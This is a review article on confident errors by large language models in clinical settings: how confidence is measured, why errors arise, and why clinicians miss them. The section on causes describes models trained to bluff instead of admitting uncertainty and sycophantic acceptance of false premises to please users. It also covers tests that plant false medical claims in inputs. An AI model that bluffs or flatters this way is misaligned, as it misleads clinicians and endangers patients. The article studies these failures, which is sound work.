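# High-confidence errors in large language models and how to catch them in clinical use

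## What a high-confidence error is and how a model's confidence is measured

A high-confidence error is a wrong output from a large language model, a program that generates text, on which a specified measure of the model's confidence is high. If the same measure is low, the output is a low-confidence error. Clinicians and hospitals use these models to suggest diagnoses and drug doses, write up consultations and answer patients' questions. Some wrong answers come with a measurable sign of low confidence, such as a different answer when someone asks the same question again. Software can use that sign to hold the answer back or send it to a person, but other wrong answers have no such sign.

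In an invented example, a doctor asks a model for the daily dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. The right dose is 500 mg, but the model answers 1,000 mg. The doctor, or more likely software between the doctor and the model, then asks the same question twice more. If the new answers are 750 mg and 250 mg, anyone comparing the three can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing the right dose. If both new answers are again 1,000 mg, each with a tidy paragraph about kidney clearance, nothing in them reveals the mistake. The first answer, the only one most doctors would ever see, could be identical in both cases.

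Scattered doses like these also occur in practice. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six free chatbots in the summer of 2025 on three cases of antibiotic dosing for patients with acute kidney injury. For each chatbot, one investigator ran every case three times in fresh browser sessions. Between runs, the recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1,000% of the lowest dose. Even 0% variation doesn't show that a dose is correct, because a chatbot can repeat the same wrong dose, which researchers call a self-consistent error.

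### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Each probability is only the chance that a token comes next, so a token can have a high probability even when the sentence it belongs to is false.

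Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is p^(1/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose the model is about to write a dose and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 1,000 mg, 0.3 to 750 mg and 0.2 to 250 mg (treating each dose as one token). The probability of 1,000 mg rises to 0.66 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.42 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should produce 1,000 mg even though the model put half its probability on other doses. Getting the same answer repeatedly at temperature 0 is therefore very little evidence that the model is confident.

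Most differences between runs are only in wording, but *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points out that one token chosen partway through can carry a different meaning and steer everything that follows. Summary scores can hide such changes. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, the older model GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on each of five attempts at the same 335 questions, but only 67% to 79% of its answers stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

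People usually call false output "hallucination", but they use the word loosely. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. This includes invented references, outdated guidelines and faulty reasoning. It also covers subtle changes in meaning. In one of their examples, a summary states that a patient denied leg swelling, when the original note recorded that she denied edema, a swelling that can occur anywhere in the body. Other researchers use different definitions. *Beyond human ears*, an article on AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note), mentions hallucination rates of around 1–3% but warns that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions.

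However it is defined, the term "hallucination" describes what is wrong with the content. A hallucination can be a high-confidence or a low-confidence error, and the model's confidence is more useful to know when choosing a check.

### Three measures of confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence and sorts them into three families. Methods in one family prompt the model to state its confidence, those in another use the probabilities of its tokens, and those in the third compare several answers to the same question.

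Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses, in words or as a number, when asked. Ren and colleagues illustrate how unreliable it can be with a made-up consultation. The model diagnoses appendicitis at confidence 98 from stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, then switches to a urinary tract infection at 95 when the patient mentions diarrhoea. Ratings from real models also cluster near the top of the scale. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The typical rating ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, and wrong answers also got high ratings.

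Those models date from 2024. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cautions that self-reported confidence is not a standardised internal measure, so a 90 may not mean the same thing for models from different companies. It may not mean the same thing even within one model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports tests of five small models from the Qwen2.5 family, in which 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. When the models could either answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers, they passed on 26.8% of the questions rated 90 or higher.

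Token probability is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text (token) it produced. This is simple to use for a multiple-choice exam question, because the answer is one letter. For a sentence, the evaluator must choose which tokens to count. For example, the four parts of "1,000 mg once daily" might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99. The usual average (the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product) is 0.81, but "1,000", the only part that could harm the patient, has a probability of 0.50.

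The token score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The measure also requires access that not every company provides, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in 2024.

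Sampling agreement is how often a model gives answers with the same meaning when asked the same question several times. The scattered doses score one in three, and the repeated dose scores three in three. Semantic entropy, a common refinement, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all the answers agree. The method requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require a full run for each sample. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten samples per question, which took about ten times the computation of a single answer.

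An answer can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a model always gives a dose of one gram, which is wrong, but splits its probability among three ways of writing it: 0.40 on "1,000 mg", 0.35 on "1 g" and 0.25 on "one gram". The token probability of the answer "1,000 mg" is then 0.40. Sampling agreement is perfect because every run gives the same dose, and the model might well state a confidence of 95 out of 100 if asked. With a cut-off of 0.8 on each measure, the error would be high-confidence by sampling agreement and stated confidence but low-confidence by token probability.

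The reverse can also happen when a model writes out its reasoning before the dose. In one run, the reasoning may lead the model to give 1,000 mg a probability of, say, 0.98. But the reasoning differs from run to run, and only four runs in ten end at 1,000 mg.

Measures of confidence often disagree about the same answer. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared sampling agreement with token probability on the wrong answers of three models across four sets of short factual questions, setting each cut-off where it best separated right answers from wrong. Depending on the model and the question set, one measure indicated high confidence and the other low for between 21% and 42% of the wrong answers. Stated confidence seems to agree even less with other measures. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, its rank correlation with the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal activations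 was 0.086, which is almost no correlation.

Whether an answer counts as confident depends as much on the cut-off as on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues had models state their confidence using five verbal labels, rescaled it to match accuracy, and set the cut-off at 0.5. Almost no answers then counted as confident, although the same models had rated themselves at 90 or higher seven times out of eight. The researchers found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high sampling agreement and only 9 of high stated confidence with low agreement, an imbalance they attributed largely to the cut-off.

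In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for high confidence more carefully. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they chose the value that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors they studied were still above the threshold. This range is not a general rate, because they only studied errors where the model had reliably answered the plain question correctly and then failed when the same question was put in another context, such as a schoolchild's plea for help. Using the natural mix of right and wrong answers would have lowered the threshold and put more errors above it.

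A claim that a system makes few high-confidence errors is therefore empty until someone says which measure, read how, and above what value.

Assured tone is a quality of the prose, separate from all three measures, and it is what a busy reader notices. Hambrick and colleagues recorded whether each chatbot's answers acknowledged uncertainty. ChatGPT's did so in 0 of 18 cases, and its daily doses varied by 469% on average between runs. Claude's did so in 18 of 18, and its doses varied by 108% on average, excluding runs in which it declined to give one. Neither chatbot often repeated a recommendation exactly. ChatGPT thus had both the most assured prose and the most variable doses in the study. Checking sampling agreement would have revealed that variation, which a reader could not see in a single answer. Hedged prose can mislead too. One of Claude's answers used correct equations to work through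 a child's drug clearance, but then recommended a daily dose well below the literature range and got the conversion to milligrams per kilogram wrong.

### Right or wrong, confident or not

Answers fall into four groups, depending on whether they are correct and whether the model's confidence is high or low. In a study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 89% of exam questions correctly. The table applies the study's reported rates to 1,000 such questions to show how many answers would fall into each group. The cut-off for each confidence measure is the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

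| Answer | By stated confidence (cut-off 92 out of 100) | By token probability (cut-off 100%, after rounding) | What it costs in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 587 | 703 | Little; the answer saves time |
| Right, low confidence | 303 | 187 | A needless check, a delay, or a good answer withheld |
| Wrong, low confidence | 81 | 96 | A check that was worth making |
| Wrong, high confidence | 29 | 14 | The error goes through unless a clinician notices it |

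Both columns show the same model answering the same questions, but the number of high-confidence errors doubles depending on how confidence is measured. The measure that gives more of these errors differs between models. For GPT-3.5, 91% of wrong answers were above the cut-off for stated confidence and 37% were above the cut-off for token probability. For Gemma 2-27b, the figures were 9.5% for stated confidence and 19% for token probability.

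Reviewers spend most of their time on right answers with low confidence. Using token probability, they would check 283 answers to find 96 errors, and a clinic that grew tired of this might loosen the cut-off and let more errors through. Boie and colleagues describe this trade-off between confident errors and withheld right answers and conclude that no single threshold suits every use. A long run of right answers with high confidence can also encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

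None of the counts reflects severity. Fourteen errors in 1,000 might all concern the preferred brand of a drug or might all be tenfold overdoses, and the confidence score would be the same. The proportions also will not carry over to a ward, because they come from multiple-choice exam questions answered by a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

### What the errors look like in clinical use

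Decision support, where a clinician asks for a diagnosis, treatment or dose, is the use most like an exam. Each question has one main answer, so all three measures can apply. Kim and colleagues give the example of a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease, for whom a model recommended tetracycline when amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. In another of their examples, a model prescribes amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. Both drugs treat infections, so either answer would look reasonable to someone who had not read the rest of the chart.

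Tone matters more in replies to patients, because they often have no way to check the content. A typical serious error would be advice to wait at home with symptoms that need emergency care. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently models gave the same advice on the same case across repeated trials. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. With the default prompt, the values ranged from 0.689 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-4.1. A model with a high kappa can still give the same wrong advice repeatedly, such as telling a patient to stay at home when they need emergency care.

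When a model writes a note or summary, it works from a recording or an existing record, and an error is a departure from that source. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that reviewers of GPT-4's summaries found a negative result on the HINTS exam (a bedside test of eye movements for patients with acute dizziness) recorded as positive, and follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that were not in the original note. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe working from simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. It recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, and a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg.

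A note like this contains dozens of claims, and a single confidence score for the whole document averages over them. Chauhan proposes splitting long text into single claims and scoring each one. Under this approach, one summary could contain a confident error and several doubtful ones. Chauhan has not tested the idea on long documents, and how to match claims across differently worded drafts is still unsolved.

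Even that would miss omissions, which *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes as the most common errors across studies of scribes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A good note has to leave some things out, since it is shorter than the conversation it records, but *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, observes that deciding what can safely be omitted requires judgment.

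If an AI scribe omits an allergy from a note, the omission has no confidence score, because there are no tokens with a probability to measure and no sentence for the model to rate. Running the scribe again and comparing the drafts helps only if another draft includes the allergy, since drafts that all omit it will agree.

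## Why language models make confident errors

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question exposes some errors but not others, depending largely on their cause. A model with no information about the right dose may give a different wrong dose on every run, while a model working from a chart that contains a wrong dose will probably repeat it, because the chart is the same each time. The four most studied causes are training that rewards guessing, failure to use what the model has learned, false statements in the input, and habitual patterns of reasoning.

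### Training that rewards guessing

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the statistics of a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that post-training teaches models to present them as facts.

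Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into true and false (a case of what computer scientists call binary classification). Take a pile in which half the statements are true, drawn from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are false, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as true if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as false otherwise. Then:

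error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of true statements, usually much smaller than |E|. The term δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

If the model classifies a falsehood as true, that falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more often than random selection from the falsehoods would. When some true statements fall below the cut-off, a calibrated model must still put about as much total probability there as real text does. Each of those true statements can hold at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the pile carries half the weight in the sorting error.

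For example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as false, including the real one, and its sorting error is one half. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model writes a date. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

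A model that always wrote "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would imitate its training text very poorly. Facts that the text mentions only once are nearly as hard for the model to get right as facts it omits. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true. The same would apply to a rare drug interaction, to the extent that it can't be predicted from the rest of pharmacology.

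Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because of the exams developers use to compare models. Most of these exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and can only guess at the other 40, each of which has four options. If it leaves those blank, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 70 and ranks higher, but makes about 30 errors. Taking off a third of a point for each wrong answer would cancel the gain, and a hospital can build a similar penalty into its own rules for releasing outputs. Without a penalty on the exams, developers who tune their models to them are selecting for bluffing. Bluffs also tend to be specific, because an examiner can give a point for "September 30" but not for "sometime in autumn".

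When a model is purely guessing among many options, its answer will almost certainly change if someone asks again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Clinical questions often have far fewer plausible answers than a question about someone's birthday. If a model guesses at random between two drugs, three runs will all pick the same drug one time in four, and all pick the wrong drug one time in eight. So an error caused by a lack of knowledge can look like a self-consistent error by chance.

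Some errors in the same paper look systematic. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues distinguish arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn, from cases where a pattern exists but the model represents it badly. Counting letters is an example of the second kind, and there is no reason to expect the model's answers in such cases to vary widely. A majority vote over any number of those runs would have produced a wrong count.

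The derivation also assumes that all the training text is true, which isn't the case for any real model. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a revised version of the paper that Kim and Jeong's definition of a medical hallucination comes from, lists incomplete and misspelled health records and outdated guidelines among the sources of error. If an old dose appears a thousand times in the training text and the new one twice, a model that gives the old dose isn't guessing, and it would probably give the same answer on every run.

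### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that a lack of knowledge could not explain, so they tested knowledge and certainty separately. A model counted as knowing the answer to a trivia question only if it was right every time, both at temperature 0 and with random sampling. In addition to the prompt in which a schoolchild asks for help, the researchers also used one with deliberate spelling mistakes about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. They measured the model's certainty in its wrong answers by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

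A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), uses the same two tests to sort errors into four groups, by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. Models were highly certain of between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers they gave despite being able to produce the right one, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. The main models were Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small models from 2024.

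Answering a plain question correctly is only indirect evidence of knowledge, so *HACK* also tests whether activation steering reduces the model's errors. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs to push its output in a chosen direction. It can bring out information the model already has but cannot supply missing information. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had passed the knowledge test and by less than 8% where it had failed. This supports the division between errors made despite knowledge and errors made from lack of it, although steering did not correct most of the errors made despite knowledge.

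A given model also seems prone to confident errors on particular questions, whatever the surrounding story. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the confident errors a model made in the schoolchild prompt with those it made in the Alice and Bob prompt, measuring overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama on one question set, with token probability as the measure of confidence, the overlap was 27%, against 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, it was 17% against 2.7%.

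Rerunning the same prompt would miss many high-confidence errors, because their low semantic entropy means that the samples agree. But the same model also consistently gave the right answer when the question was plain. Its consistency depended on the combination of question and prompt, so changing the wording may reveal errors that an identical rerun would miss.

There are three reasons to be careful with the percentages. The Alice and Bob prompt makes Alice the smarter student, has Bob answer, and adds that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a model that answers wrongly as Bob may be following its instructions. *HACK* also counts any answer that differs from the stored one as a hallucination, which could include acceptable answers that are worded differently. And nobody has shown that trivia errors occur at the same rate in clinical questions.

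Comparing versions of a model is more informative. About 20% of Mistral's errors on the schoolchild prompt had a token probability of 0.5 or higher. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. This fits Kalai's view that post-training makes models more confident in their errors, though it doesn't show that exam scoring is the cause. Using a larger model didn't help either. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more so.

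Both papers exclude cases where a model has learned something false, in order to isolate a stranger phenomenon. The outdated dose is one of those excluded cases, so the papers' percentages don't measure how common that kind of error is.

### False statements in the record

A model can also be wrong because it treats false information in its input as true. In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave models discharge notes, simulated clinical cases and social media posts that contained false medical information. For the discharge notes, they took real hospital summaries from MIMIC, a research database, and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each (HLTH, *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). One such recommendation was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold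 milk.

The models accepted the false information in almost 47% of cases when it came in a discharge note, 9% when it came in a social media post, and about 32% across all the material. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, as saying that current systems can "treat confident medical language as true by default". HLTH reports that the study used more than one million prompts and nine models, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 3.4 million prompts and 20 models.

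The gap between notes and posts seems to reflect deference to a clinical format, but part of it may come from differences between the falsehoods. People often rebut health myths that others post online, and a model may have trained on both the myths and the rebuttals, but no one has written a rebuttal to an instruction that a researcher invented for a test.

Changes in framing give better evidence about tone. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also tested false claims with common fallacies attached. Most fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. Larger models tended to accept false claims less often, with exceptions.

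In these cases the model reproduces an error in the record. A summary of the discharge note that includes the cold milk is accurate because it matches its source, but the same sentence is a dangerous error in advice to the patient. None of the rates above measures how often a model repeated itself on the same note, but there is little reason to expect its output to change between runs. Every run starts from the same false sentence, and models usually assign a high probability to tokens that copy a sentence from the input. Comparing the output with the record would also miss the error.

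Other tests put false information in the prompt and check whether the model builds on it. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 short cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and counted how often the models elaborated on the invention. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used traps that included fabricated data and nonexistent guidelines. The best model in that test, Claude 4 Sonnet, hallucinated in 29.1% of cases, and some open-source models did so in more than 57%. Because these tests are designed to cause failures, their rates don't estimate how often failures would occur on a ward.

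A rival explanation is that the model has the information to reject the false premise but goes along with it to satisfy the user. *When helpfulness backfires* attributes this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy, to training that puts too much weight on being helpful. This explanation seems most plausible when a user states the falsehood or asks for something that depends on it. It explains the discharge notes less well, because the falsehood is one line in a document and the user may have no stake in it.

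### Habitual answers and faulty reasoning

In psychology, the Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar problem triggers a familiar solution and stops people from seeing that it doesn't fit. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke the same failure in language models. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that suggest a brain bleed, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still reasoned that a bleed was possible. In another, a blood pressure reading came from an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. The researchers acknowledge that some of the questions are stranger than anything seen in a clinic.

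Other questions gave a laboratory value just past the usual cut-off for treatment, then a reason the cut-off didn't apply. Just over half of the questions included an option to seek more information. The researchers kept the medical content simple so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect bad reasoning than missing knowledge.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians had only two hours, or 72 seconds per question, so the gap might have been wider without the time limit.

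This study comes closest to measuring whether the models would change their answers. It ran each question 15 times, setting the temperature to zero where possible and changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs to vary the text without changing the medicine. It treated agreement among the runs as confidence and compared it with accuracy using the Brier score, which squares the difference between the two. If 13 of 15 runs agree on a wrong answer, confidence is 0.87 and the penalty is 0.75. If only 5 agree, the penalty is 0.11. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse. Their runs agreed on wrong answers more often than their accuracy justified.

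On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 45%, reliably wrong (correct in at most four of 15 runs) on 40%, and in between on 15%. The incorrect runs need not all have chosen the same option, so this is weaker evidence of the same error recurring than it sounds.

Errors in the order of events follow a similar pattern. HLTH (2026) reports an informal test in which a doctor gave 12 models the case of a patient whose dry cough began before she took her first dose of enalapril, a blood pressure drug. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of enalapril, and all 12 models blamed the drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even after concluding that the cough had come first. This is a single case, but it shows that a strong association can produce the same error when the question is run again or given to another model.

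*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* covered 11 models and seven tasks. Prompting models to write out their reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. The remaining errors were therefore fewer and perhaps harder. Physicians who audited these residual hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning modes make a model's errors more alike from run to run.

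Physicians may not be able to assign a cause to an error reliably by reading the answer. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, seven annotators classified errors in answers about 20 published cases. Their agreement on the type of error was 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of them read the same GPT-4o timeline and flagged three different problems: a missing gastric bypass, mishandled clinic visits and findings placed at the wrong time. If the later audit used similar judgements, its figure of 64% to 72% is a rough estimate.

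The users surveyed for the paper in late 2024 had a different idea of the causes. They most often named insufficient training data and biased training data, with 31 mentions each, followed by limitations of model architecture, with 30. Of the respondents, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The harm figure needs some care because in the paper's first version, 50 of 59 people (also 84.7%) rated the impact of hallucinations above "none", and 22 of those 50 rated it low. The respondents included more researchers than physicians.

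### Where the explanations compete

The sharpest disagreement is over the role of missing knowledge. It is central to Kalai's birthday argument, while the audit attributes most of the remaining errors to reasoning. The general-purpose models in the audited study gave a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers, against 51.3% for models with extra medical training. If missing medical facts were the main problem, one would expect the medical models to do better. However, medical models tend to be much smaller, which could account for some of the difference.

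The two accounts may also apply to different kinds of questions. A model has to recall an obscure dose, and can only guess if it doesn't know it. A case report supplies most of the facts, so the main remaining source of error is how the model combines them. Kalai's theorem covers both kinds of questions, because it applies to any error that comes from failing to separate true statements from false ones. This generality limits its use here, since the theorem gives a minimum number of errors but doesn't predict how many will repeat.

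Habitual reasoning is also hard to separate from the errors that Simhi and colleagues found. In both, the model gives a wrong answer although it can probably produce the right one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues attribute this to rigid pattern matching, but concede that expert review doesn't prove their questions measure the Einstellung effect. A model could also fail them because it handles negation badly, or because exam questions rarely include irrelevant or absurd details.

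Newer models may make confident errors for a different mix of reasons. The most recent systems named in these studies, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025, and the tests of whether models make confident errors even when they know the answer used much weaker ones. Better reasoning could remove many of the habitual errors, leaving a larger share that come from false records or outdated training text, which reasoning alone cannot correct.

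A single output rarely shows what caused an error. Suppose a model prescribes amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy. The model may have failed to account for the allergy because amoxicillin so often follows descriptions of the patient's infection in training data, or the chart may wrongly state that the patient has no allergies. The prescription would read the same in either case, and a second run would probably repeat it. Distinguishing the two causes requires checking the chart and then asking the patient.

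## Why clinicians miss confident errors

Hospitals usually leave it to the clinician who reads a model's output to check it. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulatory and legal frameworks expect the same. But when researchers plant errors in AI output, clinicians miss many of them. The reasons probably differ from case to case. A clinician may trust the model too much, or may have too many messages waiting to question an answer they would otherwise have doubted.

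### Automation bias

Automation bias is older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, attributes it to mental effort, because accepting a system's output is easier than working through the problem. It cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

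*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a clearer measurement from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

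These suggestions were only categories, so people can defer to a machine even without persuasive prose. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Bad advice can also leave clinicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI recommendations made accurate decisions far more likely, but incorrect ones made participants much less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, people also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify. A doctor can check a dose in a drug reference in a minute, but has to read a long chart to check a summary of it.

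### A randomized trial of erroneous advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow a language model's mistakes. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

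The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases (vignettes). The physicians could use conventional resources and, if they chose, read GPT-4o's diagnostic recommendation for each case. The control group got unaltered, error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, based on the accuracy of the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether each physician's first-choice diagnosis was right.

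| Outcome | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that also accounts for other influences on the scores, which in a trial like this would typically be differences between the physicians and between the cases. With only 22 people in each group, one group can easily be a little stronger by chance. Suppose the physicians who got the flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the controls if both groups had read the same recommendations. The errors must then have lowered their scores by 14.0 points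 to leave them 11.6 behind. An adjusted gap wider than the raw one usually reflects an imbalance of this kind.

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than either figure. If the averages cover all six vignettes, and the second group did as well as the controls on the three with sound advice, it averaged about 62% on the three with errors. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors had no effect on the rest, an average gap of 14 points means a gap of about 20 points among those who consulted it.

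On the other hand, the comparison may exaggerate the harm done by bad advice. The controls received correct advice, which may have raised their scores above what they would have managed alone. Part of the gap could therefore come from the help they received, but the trial had no group without AI to show how much.

The trial was also small, and its conditions differed from those in a clinic. The researchers chose the errors, so the physicians may have faced mistakes that were easier or harder to spot than GPT-4o's own. Newer models outperform GPT-4o and probably make different mistakes. Physicians working from a vignette can't examine or question the patient, and a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that training didn't prevent the effect, but it can't show whether training reduced it. A later randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation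 Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings would protect 72 similarly trained physicians.

Physicians also ignore good advice, so too much trust can't be the whole problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did well on the same kind of task. Physicians in that study must have ignored much of its good advice. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical in general could lead them to ignore even more. They need a way to tell which answers to doubt, and the text of an answer gives them little help.

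### Fluent prose

Clear writing is some evidence of a person's competence. A consultant whose letter sets out the findings in order and explains the dose has probably thought about the case. A language model writes equally well whether or not the content is right, so a reader who judges the content by the prose can be misled. The same problem may affect scores for AI-written notes. *For the record* found that these scores tended to be higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety.

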